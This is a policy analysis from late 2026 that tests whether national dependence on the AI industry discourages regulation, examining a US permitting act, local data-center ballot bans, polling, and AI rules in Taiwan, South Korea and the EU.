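Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that the Act protects the industry from the consequences of a bubble. They use the distinction between overt and covert bailouts that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. In an overt bailout, the government gives struggling companies money or guarantees their debts. In a covert bailout, it helps them in less visible ways, such as loosening rules, lowering taxes or protecting them from competitors.

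Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see the Act as the largest of several such favors. Over the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission signaled that it would exempt some data center debt from rules on packaging and selling loans. On 12 November, a week after the first big market fall, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. They argue that limiting liability would protect AI developers after episodes such as the Hugging Face break-in.

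The liability proposal fits their argument better than the Act does, because it came after AI shares had begun to fall. The Act was public in September, before Nvidia's peak, so Congress can't have written it to rescue companies from a crash that hadn't happened. Johnson (2026) points out in *Permitting the AI Bubble* that an industry coalition had asked Congress for much the same changes a year earlier. Johnson opposes the Act too, but when he wrote on 13 October, he already expected Republicans to push it through after the election.

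The Act would also do little to rescue companies in financial trouble. A company that has built more data centers than its customers will pay for needs more customers, and faster permits would help its competitors add to the surplus. The Act would do the most for companies that are short of power, which are financially healthy.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are more convincing about the timing of the votes. Congress passed the Act between the election and January, when members who had lost or were retiring could still vote. Blum reports that any version was less likely to pass under the new Democratic majority. Public hostility may therefore have made supporters hurry to pass the Act while they still could. The simple model of the two feedbacks leaves out this effect, in which expecting measures to slow AI next year makes a law that helps the industry more likely this year.

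Republicans couldn't have passed the Act alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and 15 of the Act's 62 came from Democrats. In the House, it passed 249–176 with 46 Democratic votes. Heinrich had introduced his own bill over the summer to make AI companies pay for the grid infrastructure they need. The charge on data centers probably helped win Democratic votes, though some Democrats mainly wanted power lines for wind and solar farms. *The Left is Misrepresenting the Permitting Reform Bill* (Lowman, 2026) defends the Act as a major law on climate and affordability.

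Both sides presented the Act to appeal to people who dislike data centers. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that within hours of the bill's release, environmental groups planned to link it to data centers, while some supporters claimed it wouldn't help data centers at all. The title of the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) emphasizes lower energy bills. This came four weeks after Trump called opponents of AI foolish.

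The argument has continued since the signing. *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports concern in Loudoun County, Virginia, and from Senator Tim Kaine that the Act will bring more data centers and higher bills. Loudoun relies on data centers for a larger share of its revenue than almost anywhere else, so its concern is another sign that dependence on an industry doesn't always make people want more of it.

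### Did the market fall change federal policy?

The main federal decisions were under way before shares fell. Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in December 2025 and promised in September not to limit AI. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He had also used the word "stifle" in September. The fall in shares seems to have changed how often he repeated his position more than the position itself.

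The sequence rules out only the claim that the November fall turned officials against limits on AI. Dependence may still have had an effect, because premise 2 is about officials' fear of losing investment, and that fear can be greatest during a boom, when they have most to lose. Trump, for example, might have opposed limits in September because he wanted the boom to last until the midterms.

It also does not show what would happen in a severe crash, because Congress passed the Act while unemployment claims were falling and companies were still investing.

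### Local limits and state governors

Local voters imposed the limits themselves. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, where Ruddock reports that several towns passed theirs with more than 70% of the vote. In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a ban on data centers into the city charter. The only result that favored the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

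Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, is the clearest test of the economic argument. Meta plans a $1 billion data center there, which is $50,000 for every resident. Voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Little of the $1 billion would go to residents, since most of the cost of a data center is equipment made elsewhere, but officials in other towns have probably noticed that politicians who supported the project lost their jobs.

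State officials also acted against the industry. On 21 September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers. Texas had one of the fastest-growing data center industries in the country, so premise 2 implies that its governor would protect it. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, power, air and property rights. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

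If those states all refused at once, some projects would have no site, and the local limits together would work much like a national one. But many planned projects were never likely to be built, and other states may accept projects that lose their sites.

The entrenchment feedback describes federal policy fairly well, and the backlash feedback describes what happened in towns and states. One reason for the difference is that voters can decide on a data center directly through a ballot measure, and they don't have to worry about losing office. The United States has no national referendum, so a limit on AI training would need approval from officials, who do have that worry.

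The difference may also be due to timing. Towns voted in November, whereas the Congress that passed the Act was elected in 2024. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Porter reports that Democrats are planning bills to regulate AI and data centers. Trump can veto them until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Slowing AI nationally before then would require Trump to change his mind or many Republicans to vote against him.

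The new limits and the Act can coexist, because none of the main provisions that Blum and Edwards describe would repeal a town's ban on data centers. Federal authority over interstate power lines might make it harder for states to keep data centers out by blocking their electricity supply. The vote was only a month ago, and developers may still challenge some of the measures in court.

### Do voters accept the growth argument?

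Opposition to data centers grew quickly in the year when the White House argued hardest that they were good for the economy. In Heatmap's polling, the share of Americans who would oppose one near their home rose from 42% in 2025 to 71% in October 2026. In a University of Massachusetts survey in late August, opposition was 65% overall and 52% among Republicans, according to Roll Call. In an NBC News exit poll in November, it was 76%. The three polls used different questions and groups of people, so only Heatmap's figures measure a change over time.

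These polls show that voters don't want to live near a data center, but not whether they want less AI. Someone can dislike the noise and the electricity bills and still believe that AI is good for the country. A question about local building also can't test David Sacks's claim that economic growth would be popular even if AI wasn't.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question didn't mention jobs, retirement accounts or a recession, and support for the rules would probably have been lower if it had.

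In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That is surprisingly high for an issue that had recently been missing from lists of Americans' most important problems. People tend to call a subject important when an interviewer names it, so the share who would have raised it themselves was surely lower. The question also did not cover whether these voters wanted limits on AI, though the other results make it likely that most did.

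A better test would ask one group of voters whether they support a limit on training more powerful models, and ask a second group the same question after telling them that the limit might lower growth by half a percentage point for a year. The difference in support would measure how much of the growth argument voters accept. Telling a third group that the limit would halt the economy, as Sacks put it, would show how much exaggerated warnings help the industry.

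### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's economy depends on AI far more than America's does. It grew by more than 8% in 2025, its fastest rate since 2010. Exports rose by about 35% to roughly $640 billion, and around three-quarters of them were electronic parts and computer equipment. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, accounts for more than 40% of the value of Taiwan's stock market.

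Taiwan exported about $198 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, equal to some 22% of its GDP. By a rough calculation, if a limit on American data centers reduced those exports by a fifth, Taiwan would lose about $40 billion in sales, or 4.4% of GDP. Even if two-thirds of the value of those goods came from imported parts, the loss would be around 1.5% of GDP. By comparison, the effect of the whole buildout on US GDP is about 0.3% in Furman's model.

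South Korea is less exposed but still relies heavily on chips, which made up about 24% of its exports in 2025, worth $173 billion or around 9% of GDP. Their share of exports rose to about a third in early 2026 as memory chip prices climbed. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need.

Neither Taiwan nor South Korea has done much to restrain AI companies. Taiwan's legislature passed a basic law on AI in December 2025 that sets out principles such as transparency and safety and directs ministries to classify risks, but sets no fines. South Korea passed one of the world's first broad AI laws in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in fields such as health care and hiring. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose any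 for at least a year.

Taiwan and South Korea combine high dependence on AI with gentle rules, but they are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they appear, because their dependence comes from selling hardware to foreigners. A domestic rule about labels or hospital software wouldn't affect those sales, so both countries could regulate AI at home quite strictly with little harm to their chip industries. The argument depends on how much a country would lose from the particular restriction it is considering, and by that measure their dependence is much smaller than one would infer from their export figures.

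In 2024 Taiwan's state power company stopped approving large new data centers in the north of the island because electricity was short there. Chip factories need reliable power, so protecting chipmaking, the part of the AI industry that Taiwan depends on, was a reason to restrict data centers.

Dependence may matter more for how these countries respond to other governments' limits on AI. A limit on American data centers would hurt Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, who have no vote in American elections. Their governments would have good reason to oppose it in trade talks, and an international agreement to slow AI might have to include compensation for them.

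### The European Union

The EU earns little from building AI. Its most important AI supplier is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC uses to print advanced chips. ASML's sales of about €33 billion in 2025 equaled less than 0.2% of the EU's GDP. At the end of 2025, technology companies made up less than a tenth of the value of Europe's main share index, compared with about a third of the S&P 500.

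If dependence on AI discourages regulation, a region with so little to lose would regulate more strictly, and at first the EU did. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and requires companies to test and document "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose whom to hire.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and national governments agreed to the delay in 2026. Most of the rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028.

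Fear of falling behind explains this change better than dependence does, because Europe's AI industry was still small. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was missing out on digital technology, partly because of burdensome rules, and EU leaders adopted much of the report's language. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act.

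Another reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, so some would have had to obey rules without knowing how. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considered unfair to American companies. Europe sells far more to the United States than it earns from AI, so its dependence on American trade could have protected American AI companies from European law.

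The EU kept its rules for the most powerful models. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The delay mostly affects businesses that use AI for sensitive decisions, so it probably has little effect on the pace of frontier AI.

| | How much it depends on AI | State of its rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
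| United States | The buildout adds about 0.3% to GDP, or 0.6% with share gains | No national limit on training; a new charge on data centers; many local bans |
| Taiwan | Electronics are about three-quarters of exports | Basic law without fines; limits on large data centers in the north |
| South Korea | Chips were about 24% of exports in 2025 | Broad law in force, with small fines postponed |
| European Union | ASML's sales equal less than 0.2% of GDP | Rules for powerful models in force; most high-risk rules delayed to December 2027 |

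### Dependence or fear of falling behind?

Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and the governments differ in many other ways. The EU, for example, had long regulated technology companies before AI became important. But some decisions in 2025 and 2026 would make sense under only one of the explanations.

In November 2026, while Nvidia's shares were collapsing, the Commerce Department issued an export control rule requiring data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a license before giving customers in China and other rival countries access to advanced American chips. If Trump's administration had mainly wanted to protect AI shares, it would have waited. Instead, it restricted Chinese companies and left American ones free that month, as a government that mainly feared China would.

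The Trump administration hasn't been consistent, though. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Officials who feared falling behind China should have opposed the deal, unless they believed it would keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued to them.

It is hard to tell from officials' own explanations why they oppose regulating AI. Trump talks about China to reporters, about riches to governors and about retirement accounts to voters. All three reasons favor the same policy, so he doesn't need to decide which matters most to him. Fear of China is also a more respectable reason to give than fear of a bad year on the stock market.

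The two fears also overlap. European leaders who worry about missing the AI boom are thinking partly of jobs and tax revenue they don't have yet. Hoping for these gains can make them as reluctant to regulate as depending on them would. On present evidence, fear of falling behind explains the EU's delay better than dependence does, and it explains at least as much of American policy.

The difference between officials who oppose limits on AI for the sake of growth and those who oppose them out of fear of China would matter most if AI share prices stayed low through 2027. The first group would have less reason to oppose limits, but the second might have more if Chinese companies kept investing while American ones cut back.
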